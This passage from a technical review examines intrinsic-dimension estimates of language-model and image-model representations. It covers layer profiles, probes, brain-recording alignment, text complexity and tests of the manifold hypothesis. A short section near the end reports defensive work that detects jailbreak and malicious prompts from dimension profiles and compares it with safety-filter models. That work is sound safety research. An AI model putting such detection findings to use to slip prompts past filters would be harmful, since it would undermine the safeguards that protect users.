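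*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* compared the dimension of the last layer's MLP output with accuracy on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the six Llama models and for a wider group of models that beat the baseline. A negative value means that models with a lower dimension tended to answer more accurately.

| Questions | Llama models | Models above baseline |
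|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (COPA) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| Cause and effect (COLD) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| News topics | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| Science and technology | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| Humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Other subjects | −0.44 | 0.06 |

The study concludes that the dimension is at best a very weak proxy for accuracy and that the correlation "disappears" in the wider group. It does disappear for the knowledge questions in the last four rows, but it remains strong for both sets of film reviews and one set on cause and effect. These strong correlations are based on very few models. The average accuracies listed beside the correlations match groups of only four to eight models that exclude Phi-2, although Phi-2 easily beat the baseline on most of these tasks. The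 −0.81 for one set of film reviews comes from four models. Adding Phi-2, which answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with a dimension of 16.2, changes it to −0.54. For the other set of film reviews, adding Phi-2 changes the correlation from −0.66 to −0.45.

Pairs of related models show no consistent pattern either. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a dimension of 9.4 and an accuracy of 78%, compared with 18.6 and 59% for the original. In Llama 2 13B, tuning for chat raised the accuracy from 70% to 75% and the dimension from 12.6 to 14.9.

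The same study put up to 50 solved arithmetic examples before a question for Pythia models of different sizes. Adding examples generally raised accuracy and lowered the dimension of the last layer, most clearly in the larger models, although the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. Some smaller models became less accurate after a certain number of examples. Comparing prompts within one model is better evidence than comparing different models, because the weights stay the same. But the examples also indicate what kind of answer to give, which could both improve accuracy and narrow the range of final representations.

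### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different layers. In image classifiers, training raises the estimated dimension in the middle layers and lowers it near the output, so a better-trained network can have both a higher peak and a lower final dimension. The language-model results loosely fit this pattern. Higher peaks accompany better prediction and, on some tasks, lower final dimensions accompany better answers. Pythia does not fit, because its dimension grew at every layer during training.

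The tasks also differ. The 14 classifiers sorted photographs into the categories they were trained on, so a last layer can discard any information that does not distinguish those categories. Losing that information could hurt when a new category depends on it, and Elmoznino and Bonner found high dimension useful for new categories. Testing whether the two findings conflict would require measuring both kinds of dimension at the same layer of the same networks, and testing each network on old and new categories.

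Experiments that change only the dimension are harder to find. Pope and colleagues varied the dimension of the data, and Ma and colleagues changed the labels in response to the dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues lowered the dimension of later layers by adding noise to the weights, but they were testing why dimension falls with depth. Cheng and colleagues identify two missing experiments for language models: removing layers inside and outside the peak in dimension, and limiting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes text.

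Such experiments would need care, because the estimate at a layer can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. The output of a classifier depends on the last hidden representation *h* only through the product Wh, where *W* is the matrix of output weights. Choose any invertible matrix *A*, and replace *h* by Ah and *W* by WA⁻¹. Since

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

the network gives the same answer for every image, old or new. But if *A* stretches one direction far enough, the estimated dimension drops towards 1, while the limit dimension stays the same. A low estimate at the last hidden layer therefore cannot by itself make a network generalize. If limiting the dimension helps, it has to do so by changing which weights the training finds.

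## Which layers hold abstract and transferable content

A network's last layer is often not the best source of information about its input. The final layers of a language model must predict one next token, and those of a model that generates images must produce one colour, so both may discard information about the subject of the text or picture. Several groups have used the ID profile to look for better layers, and two of their findings about abstract content seem to disagree. Abstract content here means information that no single pixel or token contains, such as an object's category or whether a sentence makes sense. In protein and image transformers, Valeriani and colleagues found the most abstract content in the low-dimensional layers after the ID peak. In language models, Cheng and colleagues found that it first appears in the peak itself.

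### Neighbours with the same label

Valeriani and colleagues measured content with the neighbourhood overlap, which they also used to compare consecutive blocks. For *N* inputs and two layers *l* and *m*, it is

χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(l) · Aᵢⱼ(m)

where Aᵢⱼ(l) is 1 if input *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* at layer *l*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum counts the neighbours that input *i* has at both layers. To measure content, they replaced A(m) with a matrix whose entries are 1 where *i* and *j* have the same label. The overlap is then the average share of a point's nearest neighbours that have its label, and computing it requires no training.

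The test of the iGPT image models used 300 photographs from each of 300 ImageNet categories. Overlap here is the average fraction of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its own category, and random neighbours would give about 0.003. The overlap peaked at 0.15 in the small model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the large one. All three peaks were at a relative depth of about 0.4, where the estimated dimension dips in the two larger models. Doimo adds that the categories do not form separate clusters in iGPT even at the dip, although images of the same category are close neighbours there.

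For the ESM-2 protein models, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins that share a structure inherited from a common ancestor even if their sequences now differ greatly. The 10,256 sequences came from 288 superfamilies, each with at least two families of closer relatives. Valeriani and colleagues did not count neighbours from the same family, so near-copies could not raise the overlap. With k = 10, the overlap was negligible at the input, grew steadily through the ID peak, reached about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau and fell to about 0.4 in the last layer.

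They therefore propose choosing a layer without labels by taking the one where the ID profile has a relative minimum after the first peak. They tested this on ProtT5, another protein model, where searching for each protein's nearest relative in a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6%.

The rule works less well for the smallest iGPT because its estimated dimension keeps falling towards the output, leaving no dip to choose. Its overlap still peaks at 40% of the depth. For the three image models, always choosing the block at that depth would have worked at least as well as the rule.

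### Information imbalance

Cheng and colleagues compared layers with a different measure, the information imbalance. Let A and B be two representations of the same *N* inputs. For each input *i*, find its nearest neighbour *j* in A, and then look up the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* in B, where the nearest has rank 1. The information imbalance is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N:

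Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ rᵢⱼ(B), summed over the pairs (i, j) with rᵢⱼ(A) = 1

If the neighbours in A are unrelated to those in B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If every nearest neighbour is the same in both, Δ is 2/N, or almost 0. With 10,000 inputs, a Δ of 0.1 means an average rank of 500.

This measure is asymmetric, unlike the neighbourhood overlap. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over a square, A holds both coordinates and B holds only the first. Points close together in the square have similar first coordinates, so Δ(A → B) is only about 0.01. But points with similar first coordinates can lie far apart in the square, so Δ(B → A) is about 0.5.

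In the language models, the information imbalance from a layer to the first layer rose to a local maximum around the ID peak, though less clearly in OLMo. Texts that are neighbours at the peak are therefore often far apart at the input. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the peak layers hold higher-level information. But a last-token vector at the input reflects little besides the final token. The result therefore shows that the peak layers group texts by more than the final token, but it doesn't identify what other information they use.

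They also compared layers of different models. The values below 0.1 were concentrated where both models were in their ID peaks, so models trained separately arrange the same texts in similar ways there. Linear CKA, a more common measure of similarity between representations, gave broadly similar results. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest peaks, predicted neighbours in the other models better than neighbours in those models predicted theirs. Some low values also appeared outside the peaks, so representations can be similar across models without having a high dimension.

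### Probes and transfer to other tasks

To identify what each layer encodes, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the last-token representations at every layer. Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units and was trained on a task from a collection that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018.

| Task | What the probe has to detect | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | falls sharply from around the start of the peak |
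| Word content | which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | drops after the first few layers, then partly recovers after the peak |
| Bigram shift | whether two adjacent words have swapped places | levels off within the peak |
| Coordination inversion | whether two joined clauses have swapped places | levels off within the peak |
| Odd man out | whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | levels off within the peak |

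Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the probes were not simply memorizing their training sentences. However, Cheng and colleagues dropped five other tasks from the collection. Accuracy was near its ceiling at all layers in three, and the results of the other two, which concern grammatical structure, were hard to interpret. The evidence about syntax therefore comes from a single task.

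OPT makes the result more convincing. Its intrinsic-dimension peak starts about ten layers later than in the other models, and its probes for word order and meaning also level off later. Its accuracy on sentence length stays fairly stable until the peak begins. This delay shows that these changes don't always happen at a fixed depth.

The same pattern held for two practical tasks, detecting toxic comments and judging whether a film review is positive. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer without changing the model. In all five models, accuracy reached roughly its final level within the ID peak and stayed there.

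### Probes and neighbours can favour different layers

Cheng and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Valeriani and colleagues partly because of method. They trained classifiers on the last token's representation, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours. The models were also trained differently, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the iGPT models learned to predict the next pixel much as language models learn to predict the next token, and their abstract content was still clearest in the dip in intrinsic dimension.

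There is little direct evidence on the effects of averaging. Valeriani and colleagues found that it lowered the estimates for an image classifier but kept the shape of the profile. They did not check whether it changes which layer has the highest overlap.

The evidence on neighbours and classifiers is somewhat better, because both groups tested language models on the sentiment of film reviews. In a preliminary test of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Valeriani and colleagues found that neighbour overlap with the sentiment labels was highest at the first dip in the ID profile, at a relative depth of 0.3. Even there it was only about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random neighbours. Cheng and colleagues' classifiers reached their full accuracy earlier in the profile, during the peak. The models and review collections differ, but the task is nearly the same, which suggests that the method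 of measurement is one source of the disagreement.

The two methods can favour different layers. Suppose one coordinate of a representation is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and 100 other coordinates are random, with variance 1, and independent of the label. A probe can read the label perfectly from the first coordinate. But the squared distance between two points averages about 200 if their labels agree and 204 if they differ, and it varies by more than 20 from pair to pair, so in a cloud of 1,000 points only about 60% of nearest neighbours would share a label, against 50% by chance. If a later layer removes 95 of the random coordinates, the probe does no better, but nearly all nearest neighbours share a label and the estimated dimension falls to about 5.

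On this account, information becomes available in the peak, and later layers then remove the variation that kept neighbour-based measures from detecting it. The findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues locate the first layers where a probe succeeds, while Valeriani and colleagues locate the layers where distances depend mainly on the label. Neither group tested this explanation. A direct test would apply both measures to the averaged and last-token representations of one model.

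### Question topics and answers

*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, which shares three authors with Valeriani's study, examined last-token representations of 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. At each layer, the study grouped the representations into clusters around the places where points were densest, a method that needs no trained probe. It then compared the clusters with the subjects and with the answer letters using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical.

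| Model | Clusters and subjects, five examples in the prompt | Layer of that maximum | Clusters and answers, five examples | Clusters and answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 4 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 5 | below 0.05 | about 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 7 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |

In Llama 3 8B, the estimated dimension peaked around layer 16. The clusters of questions matched the subjects best long before this layer and matched the answers only after it. The peak therefore separates subject content from answer content in these models, and neither is clearest at the peak. Fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers. It raised the peak from 14 to 21 dimensions, but the early layers still grouped questions much as before.

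The early subject clusters may partly reflect text shared between prompts rather than abstract content. The benchmark supplies only five example questions per subject. If the examples came from the same subject as the question, as is usual with this benchmark, every prompt on one subject contained the same five examples in some order. When prompts had no examples, the index stayed below 0.27 in every model. However, clusters of related subjects, such as physics, chemistry and mathematics, lay close together, which shared examples alone do not explain.

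The order is different in image classifiers. In ResNet152, Doimo found that the representations at layer 34 formed a single dense region with no sign of the categories. By layer 97 they had split into animals and objects, and clusters for individual categories formed only around layer 140, close to the output. A classifier is trained to predict categories, so training does not push its last layers to discard category information.

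### Middle layers on embedding tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's representations on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (a masked language model) and Mamba (which is not a transformer). In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers could account for part of this gain, but is unlikely to produce one as large as 16%.

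Skean and colleagues associate the middle layers with compression, where Cheng and colleagues found expansion. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the tokens of one prompt spread over linear directions, using an entropy of the same kind as the von Neumann entropy. In Pythia and Mamba, this entropy fell markedly in the middle layers and then rose again. Both results can hold because they concern different point clouds. The tokens of one text can move closer together while the final tokens of many texts spread out. Middle layers can also perform well without a marked drop in entropy. The drop was much weaker in BERT, but its middle layers still outperformed its last layer.

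### Predicting brain recordings

Brain recordings can be used to compare layers without a hand-made task. Researchers play stories to people in a scanner, feed the same words to a language model, and fit a linear map from one layer's representations to the activity at each point in the brain. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on stories left out of the fit. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists many studies in which this score is highest in the intermediate or mid-to-late layers.

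Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, asked whether the ID profile accounts for this. They used four models from the OPT and Pythia families, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. A layer's score correlated with its intrinsic dimension at 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the model. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the score peaked at layer 17, where the error in predicting the next token from the layer also began to drop sharply. They conclude that early layers build up a description of the text and later layers turn it into a prediction.

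These correlations are not specific to intrinsic dimension. The number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance correlated about as strongly, at 0.86 to 0.96. The participation ratio also correlated strongly in the three OPT models, but its correlation in Pythia was −0.05. Any two curves that rise and fall once over the layers will correlate strongly, so a high correlation within a single model is less impressive.

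In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, the same two researchers and Aditya Vaidya tested nine models, three of them speech models, and added recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. The layer that best predicted the brain was usually at most one layer away from the ID peak, and never more than five. They also compared dimension with surprisal, calculated by decoding a next-token prediction from every layer. In the fMRI data, surprisal explained nothing once they took dimension into account. In the electrode data, it still mattered, but only about a quarter as much as dimension.

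Pythia's training tests this match better than the finished models do, because the layers stay the same while their contents change. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the ID peak shifted during training and settled at layer 13, while the best layer for predicting brain activity ended up at layer 13 for fMRI and 12 for electrode recordings. This is good evidence that the match is not just a result of both curves peaking near the middle of a network.

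The one clear exception was the smaller speech model WavLM-base-plus, where the correlation between dimension and fMRI score was −0.14. The researchers attribute this to the model's resemblance to the auditory cortex, which processes the sound of speech more than its meaning.

### Whether dimension causes the content

None of these results shows that a high or low dimension produces abstract content. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested the idea most directly in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, and found evidence against it. They gave each word a random vector, passed it through a fixed random transformation and used the output to predict brain activity. Increasing the output's dimension always improved the prediction, but the score levelled off at about 0.04, even above 150 dimensions. The best layers of the real models scored above 0.1 with a lower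 dimension. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language.

Training layer 9 of WavLM-base-plus to predict the fMRI recordings made it better at predicting brain activity. The layer also held more information about meaning and had a higher intrinsic dimension after training. This supports a common origin for the three properties, since training on one goal raised them all. It does not show that the extra dimensions caused the better prediction, because the training changed the weights in many ways at once.

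The researchers write that high dimension is necessary but not sufficient for predicting the brain well. The random features support only the claim that it is not sufficient. In the analysis of question topics and answers in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, Llama 2 7B had no ID peak, but its clusters changed in the middle of the network in the same way as the other models' clusters. This is a reason to doubt that a peak is necessary for the change in content.

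The estimated dimension alone is also not enough to predict what a probe will find. Stretching the representations along one direction lowers the estimate, but a linear probe can undo the stretch by adjusting its weights. The stretch does change which points are nearest neighbours, so a label could dominate the distances at one layer but not at another, even though both layers hold the same information.

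## Comparing texts by the dimension of their representations

Researchers also use the estimated dimension to compare texts. They feed two sets of texts to the same model, estimate the dimension at the same layer, and take the set with the higher estimate to be more complex for that model. This conclusion is safe only if the sets match in everything else that changes the estimate, mainly the number of points, text length and the variety of words.

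### Sentence constructions

Baroni and colleagues controlled these factors more strictly than most. They used templates to generate pairs of English sentences, one more complex than the other according to linguists or experiments on human readers. They then used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last-token representations in six language models. The pairs were of the following kinds.

| Contrast | Simpler sentence | More complex sentence |
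|---|---|---|
| Coordination or subordination | Mary is dreaming and the judge is writing | Mary is dreaming that the judge is writing |
| Right-branching or centre-embedding | Sarah praised the driver that was waiting | The driver that Sarah praised was waiting |
| Unambiguous or ambiguous attachment | The son of the woman who was pregnant fell ill | The sister of the woman who was pregnant fell ill |

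In the last pair, only the woman can be pregnant in the simpler sentence, but either person can be in the other.

The first two contrasts are well matched, because both sentences of a pair have the same length and the same words, except that "that" replaces "and" in the first contrast. Baroni and colleagues repeated each estimate on five separate sets of 10,000 sentences. All these sentences end in one of 65 verbs, so about 150 sentences in a set share each final verb, and a sentence's two nearest neighbours can easily be among them. Both constructions are therefore in what Osman and colleagues call the local regime. The ambiguity sets have only 2,176 sentences each, and the nouns differ within a pair.

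The main experiment on coordination and subordination used sentences of four clauses, about 18 words long. The ID profiles of the two sentence types overlapped in the early layers and separated at or just before the layers where ID peaks for ordinary text, or earlier in Qwen. From there on, the subordinated sentences had the higher ID. The gap was weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two, so the word "that" alone does not produce it.

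Centre-embedded sentences had a higher dimension than right-branching ones only before the ID peak. After the peak the two profiles merged, and in four of the six models the order reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this happens because they measured the last token, and only the right-branching sentences end inside a nested clause. Consistent with this explanation, when they moved the nested clause to the middle of the simpler sentence ("The politicians that were waiting advised the potters"), its dimension stayed below that of the centre-embedded sentence throughout. The dimension measured at the last token can therefore depend as much on where the sentence ends as on how complex it is.

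Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher dimension at most layers. This is the weakest of the three results, because the gap is small, the sets are small and they use different nouns.

The dimension estimates may partly reflect how predictable the sentences are. Average surprisal per token was higher for the more complex sentences in every model, by 0.24 to 0.76 nats (natural-log units) for subordination, 0.14 to 0.40 for centre-embedding and 0.02 to 0.11 for ambiguity. Baroni and colleagues report all these differences as significant, but the smallest, in Pythia, is no larger than the standard error of either mean. The gaps in dimension are also clearest for subordination and smallest for ambiguity. But surprisal alone does not explain why the gaps appear at different depths.

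Removing layers gave some evidence that the ID peak matters for nested sentences. Baroni and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy as how often the model still predicted the same next token, though the original prediction may not have been better than the new one. In four of the six models, accuracy on subordinated sentences dropped sharply when they removed layers in the peak. In Qwen the drop came just after the peak, and in Gemma it was larger for coordinated sentences. The other two contrasts showed no such difference.

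### Word classes

Open word classes, such as nouns and verbs, easily gain new members, while closed classes, such as prepositions and articles, hardly change. *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) compares the two in BERT and GPT-2, using English web texts with grammatical annotations. In both models, open-class words, longer tokens, and predicates on which several other words depend had higher-dimensional representations than short function words.

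Osman and colleagues point out that the open and closed classes in this study also differ in the variety of their words and grammatical contexts, and that Domenichelli and colleagues did not separate these factors. When Osman and colleagues matched the vocabularies of nouns and prepositions in their own data, the order of the two classes' dimensions reversed. Domenichelli and colleagues' finding therefore holds for word classes as they occur in running text, but it does not show that a typical noun varies more with its context than a typical preposition.

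*What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) makes better-matched comparisons, but it studies static embeddings, a simpler kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector, here with 300 entries. Every point is a different word, so samples of equal size also have vocabularies of equal size, and the paper compares words of similar frequency. Among words that occur 100 to 1,000 times, all classes needed 192 to 204 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. Among more frequent words, nouns needed 3 to 22 more components than verbs, and verbs needed 39 to 62 more than other words.

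The order depends on the measure, though. When the paper instead measured how many dimensions are needed to preserve a word's nearest neighbours, words other than nouns and verbs needed more dimensions than verbs did, among words occurring 1,000 to 10,000 times. These are linear dimensions, so they do not show which class has the higher intrinsic dimension.

### The tokens of a single text

The tokens of a single text also form a point cloud, whose dimension can be compared with how well the model predicts the text. Viswanathan and colleagues did this for their 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens, estimating the dimension with GRIDE from the second and fourth neighbours. In Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT, the logarithm of the dimension correlated positively with average surprisal from the early layers onwards, with p-values below 0.01 at every layer, so texts that were harder to predict tended to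 have higher-dimensional clouds. Two other estimators, ESS and TLE, gave the same result in Llama.

They explain the correlation by working backwards from the output. The model multiplies each final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In Llama, the log dimension of the last layer correlated at 0.98 with that of the logits, and the log dimension of the logits correlated at 0.6 with the average entropy of the predictions. Entropy is the expected surprisal under the model's own probabilities, and averaged over 1,024 tokens it nearly equals the actual surprisal. The dimension of earlier layers correlated with that of the last layer at more than 0.6, which may be why dimension already correlates with surprisal in early layers.

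A toy model illustrates the step from dimension to entropy. If *D* words are possible and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, the expected entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is about ln D − 0.42 for large *D*. It is 1.93 for 10 words and 2.60 for 20. However, the toy model ties the dimension to the number of possible words, and real logits need not obey this. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves the dimension of the cloud unchanged but makes nearly every prediction almost certain.

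The evidence within the network is also mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues decoded a prediction from each layer and compared its entropy with the dimension of that layer's representations. The correlation was above 0.5 from the early layers onward in GPT-2 and from the middle layers onward in Pythia. In Llama and OPT the correlation was not positive until the late layers, and in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20.

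The texts in the surprisal experiment all have the same length, and therefore the same number of points, but their vocabularies differ. A repetitive text is easier to predict, and its tokens probably also form a lower-dimensional cloud. Word order matters too, because shuffling a text's tokens raises its dimension. For one text, the ID peak in Llama rose as Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled smaller and smaller blocks, from 256 tokens down to single tokens.

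This correlation has the opposite sign to the one Cheng and colleagues found, in which higher peaks went with lower surprisal. The two results can both be true, because Cheng and colleagues compared models and corpora using the last tokens of many texts, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared texts within one model using all their tokens.

### Genre and repetition

The result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*. They estimated the persistent-homology dimension of the token cloud of each of 172,750 texts, written by people or language models and at least 150 tokens long. The dimension correlated clearly with a text's total prediction loss, but only weakly with its loss per token. They conclude that dimension and predictability are essentially unrelated after accounting for length.

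Length cannot explain the correlation Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their texts were equally long. The choice of texts is a more likely explanation. Pedashenko and colleagues found that some dependence on loss remained among texts of very low dimension, and they had excluded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18. Viswanathan and colleagues' collection includes many kinds of source, so it may contain more highly repetitive material. The groups also used different estimators, and running both on the same texts would show how much this matters.

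Pedashenko and colleagues found an average dimension of about 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinion and fiction. The order was nearly the same in representations from Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa. Dimension was higher in texts with more varied words and lower in texts that repeated words across sentences. Scientific prose repeats its technical terms, so vocabulary may account for much of the difference between genres. Pedashenko and colleagues did not match the genres for vocabulary, and regard the repetition as part of what makes scientific text simple for a model.

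Syntax had little effect in this study, although Baroni and colleagues found that nesting raised the dimension in their constructed sentences. The two findings are compatible because the cloud of one text's tokens mostly reflects which words it uses and how often, while Baroni and colleagues held the words fixed and measured only the last token.

To test whether style affects dimension, Pedashenko and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite 40 human texts in styles associated with high or low dimension. More personal or narrative rewrites raised the average dimension to between about 8.9 and 9.6. The formal styles had no consistent effect. Rewriting also changes the words and often the length, so the test does not isolate the effect of style.

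### The steps of a solution

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* measured the dimension of the vectors from which a model predicts each next token as it solves arithmetic problems. It reports a lower dimension in the middle layers, where most studies of ordinary text find a peak. A probe trained to recognize patterns such as ABBA in one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") transferred best to another set ("oil pig pig oil") at similar depths. The paper interprets the low dimension as a sign that these layers represent abstract rules.

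The point cloud contains every step of every solution, so the estimate cannot show whether the dimension rises or falls as a solution proceeds. Successive steps also share nearly all their preceding text, so many of a point's nearest neighbours may be other steps of the same solution.

### Detecting machine-written text and false answers

Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) proposed using dimension to detect machine-written text. According to Pedashenko and colleagues, Tulchinskii's group found that the tokens of texts from early GPT models had a lower persistent-homology dimension than those of human texts, so a simple threshold could separate the two. Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to documents written partly by humans and partly by machines, and used local changes in dimension to find the boundary between the two parts.

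The difference shrinks for newer models, according to a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues that Pedashenko and colleagues cite. Pedashenko and colleagues' own results suggest one reason. Looping, repetitive text has an extremely low dimension, and weak models produce more of it, so this clue disappears as models write more fluently. Genre also affects dimension, which Tulchinskii and colleagues had not expected. A threshold that flags low-dimensional text would tend to flag a human's scientific abstract before a machine's short story. A fair test therefore has to match genre. It also has to match length, because each token is one of the points used to estimate the dimension.

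Yin and colleagues (2024) used local dimension, the dimension around a single point, to detect false answers to questions. According to Osman and colleagues, Yin's group found that a model's false answers had a higher dimension than correct reference answers. If so, the two sets of answers differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are true, and a cleaner test would compare the model's own true and false answers.

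Local estimates are also noisy. At a true dimension of 20, the Levina–Bickel estimator needs 67 neighbours to reduce the standard deviation at a single point to 2.5, and even then a single answer at dimension 20 is hard to tell from one at 25. Averages over many answers can differ clearly even when a judgement about any one answer is unreliable.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested a third detection task, identifying prompts meant to make a model misbehave. They measured the token cloud of each prompt at every layer of Llama and trained a linear classifier on the resulting profile, using up to 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless prompts. They trained a second classifier on the entropy of the prediction decoded from each layer. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy for two ranges of prompt length.

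| Test set | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 400–500 tokens | Entropy, 400–500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 88% | 97% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models that serve as safety filters, reached only 52% to 80% on the longer prompts. However, they were not trained on these test sets, while both classifiers were trained on 80% of the same data.

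The jailbreak results are hard to trust. Dimension does far better than entropy on prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and far worse on slightly shorter ones, which suggests that the two groups differ in something besides length. In the attack set, the harmless examples came from a general text corpus, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish ordinary prose from instructions. Prompts in the longer range can also differ twofold in length, and therefore in number of points. Cutting every prompt to the same number of tokens, as in the surprisal experiment, would remove that difference.

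## Whether representations lie on manifolds

An estimator of intrinsic dimension returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. If half of the points lie on a 5-dimensional sheet and the other half on a separate 20-dimensional one, maximum-likelihood TwoNN gives about 8, the harmonic mean of the two dimensions. A low estimate at some layer therefore shows that neighbouring representations differ in few directions, but not what shape the representations form.

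The manifold hypothesis is a stronger claim. A connected manifold has the same dimension at every point. In the usual version it is also smooth, with no corners or spikes, and it cannot branch or contain isolated points. A plane with a line standing on it is not a manifold, because it looks like neither a line nor a plane around the point where they meet.

Counting neighbours can expose such a failure. Suppose the line and the plane hold one point per unit of length and of area. Around a point on the line that lies one unit above the plane, a ball of radius 1 holds 2 points, while a ball of radius 2 holds 3 points from the line and 3π, or about 9.4, from the plane. The slope of the logarithm of the count against ln *r* is 1 up to radius 1 but averages 2.6 between radius 1 and radius 2. On a manifold the slope stays close to the dimension as long as the ball is small compared with the manifold's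 bends, so a sudden rise is a warning sign.

### A test with a guarantee

Some smooth curve fits any finite sample, so a test has to limit how the manifold may bend. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* sets a maximum volume *V* and a minimum reach τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A ring of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Two parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of at most 0.1.

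The user also chooses a dimension *d*, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. From random samples of a distribution inside a ball of radius 1, the algorithm reports one of two answers:

- There is a *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C, and the mean squared distance of the data from it is at most Cε.
- There is no *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ that has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

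The constant *C* depends only on *d*. At least one of the statements is always true, and in borderline cases both are. The algorithm reports a true statement with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of samples it needs is of the order of

n = [ N_p · ln⁴(N_p/ε) + ln(1/δ) ] / ε², with N_p = V · [ 1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2) ]

The main achievement is that the ambient dimension does not appear. But the numbers are enormous even for a simple surface. For a sphere of radius 0.5 (area 3.14, reach 0.5) and ε = 0.01, N_p is about 640 and *n* is about 10¹¹, before any constant factor. The number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with *n*. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the work leaves out the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. The work remains useful as a model of a testable claim, with a stated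 dimension, tolerance and limit on bending.

Noise also makes it harder to tell whether representations lie on a manifold. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) derives a limit from a 2018 result by Fefferman and colleagues on fitting a manifold to points with Gaussian noise of size σ in each of *D* coordinates. The guaranteed error of the fit is proportional to a quantity that is at least σ√D, the typical length of the noise vector, which is 64σ for 4,096 coordinates. That quantity is also at least as large as a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where *n* is the number of points and *d* is the manifold's dimension. Halving this term takes about 2^d times as many points, or about a million times as many for *d* = 20. Another method might have a better guarantee, but this result gives no reason to think that 10,000 noisy activations could show whether representations lie on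 a manifold.

### Separate pieces in image data

In small problems, the manifold itself can be identified. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* cites a study of 3 × 3 image patches, each a point with nine coordinates. The study found that these points lie close to a two-dimensional Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side.

A single manifold is a less natural guess for larger images. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) credits Gilad Lerman and collaborators with observing that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than one. The main difficulty is then sorting the points into their manifolds. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) used class labels for this in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They note that separate manifolds of equal dimension still count as one manifold, so the single-manifold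 hypothesis fails only if the dimensions differ.

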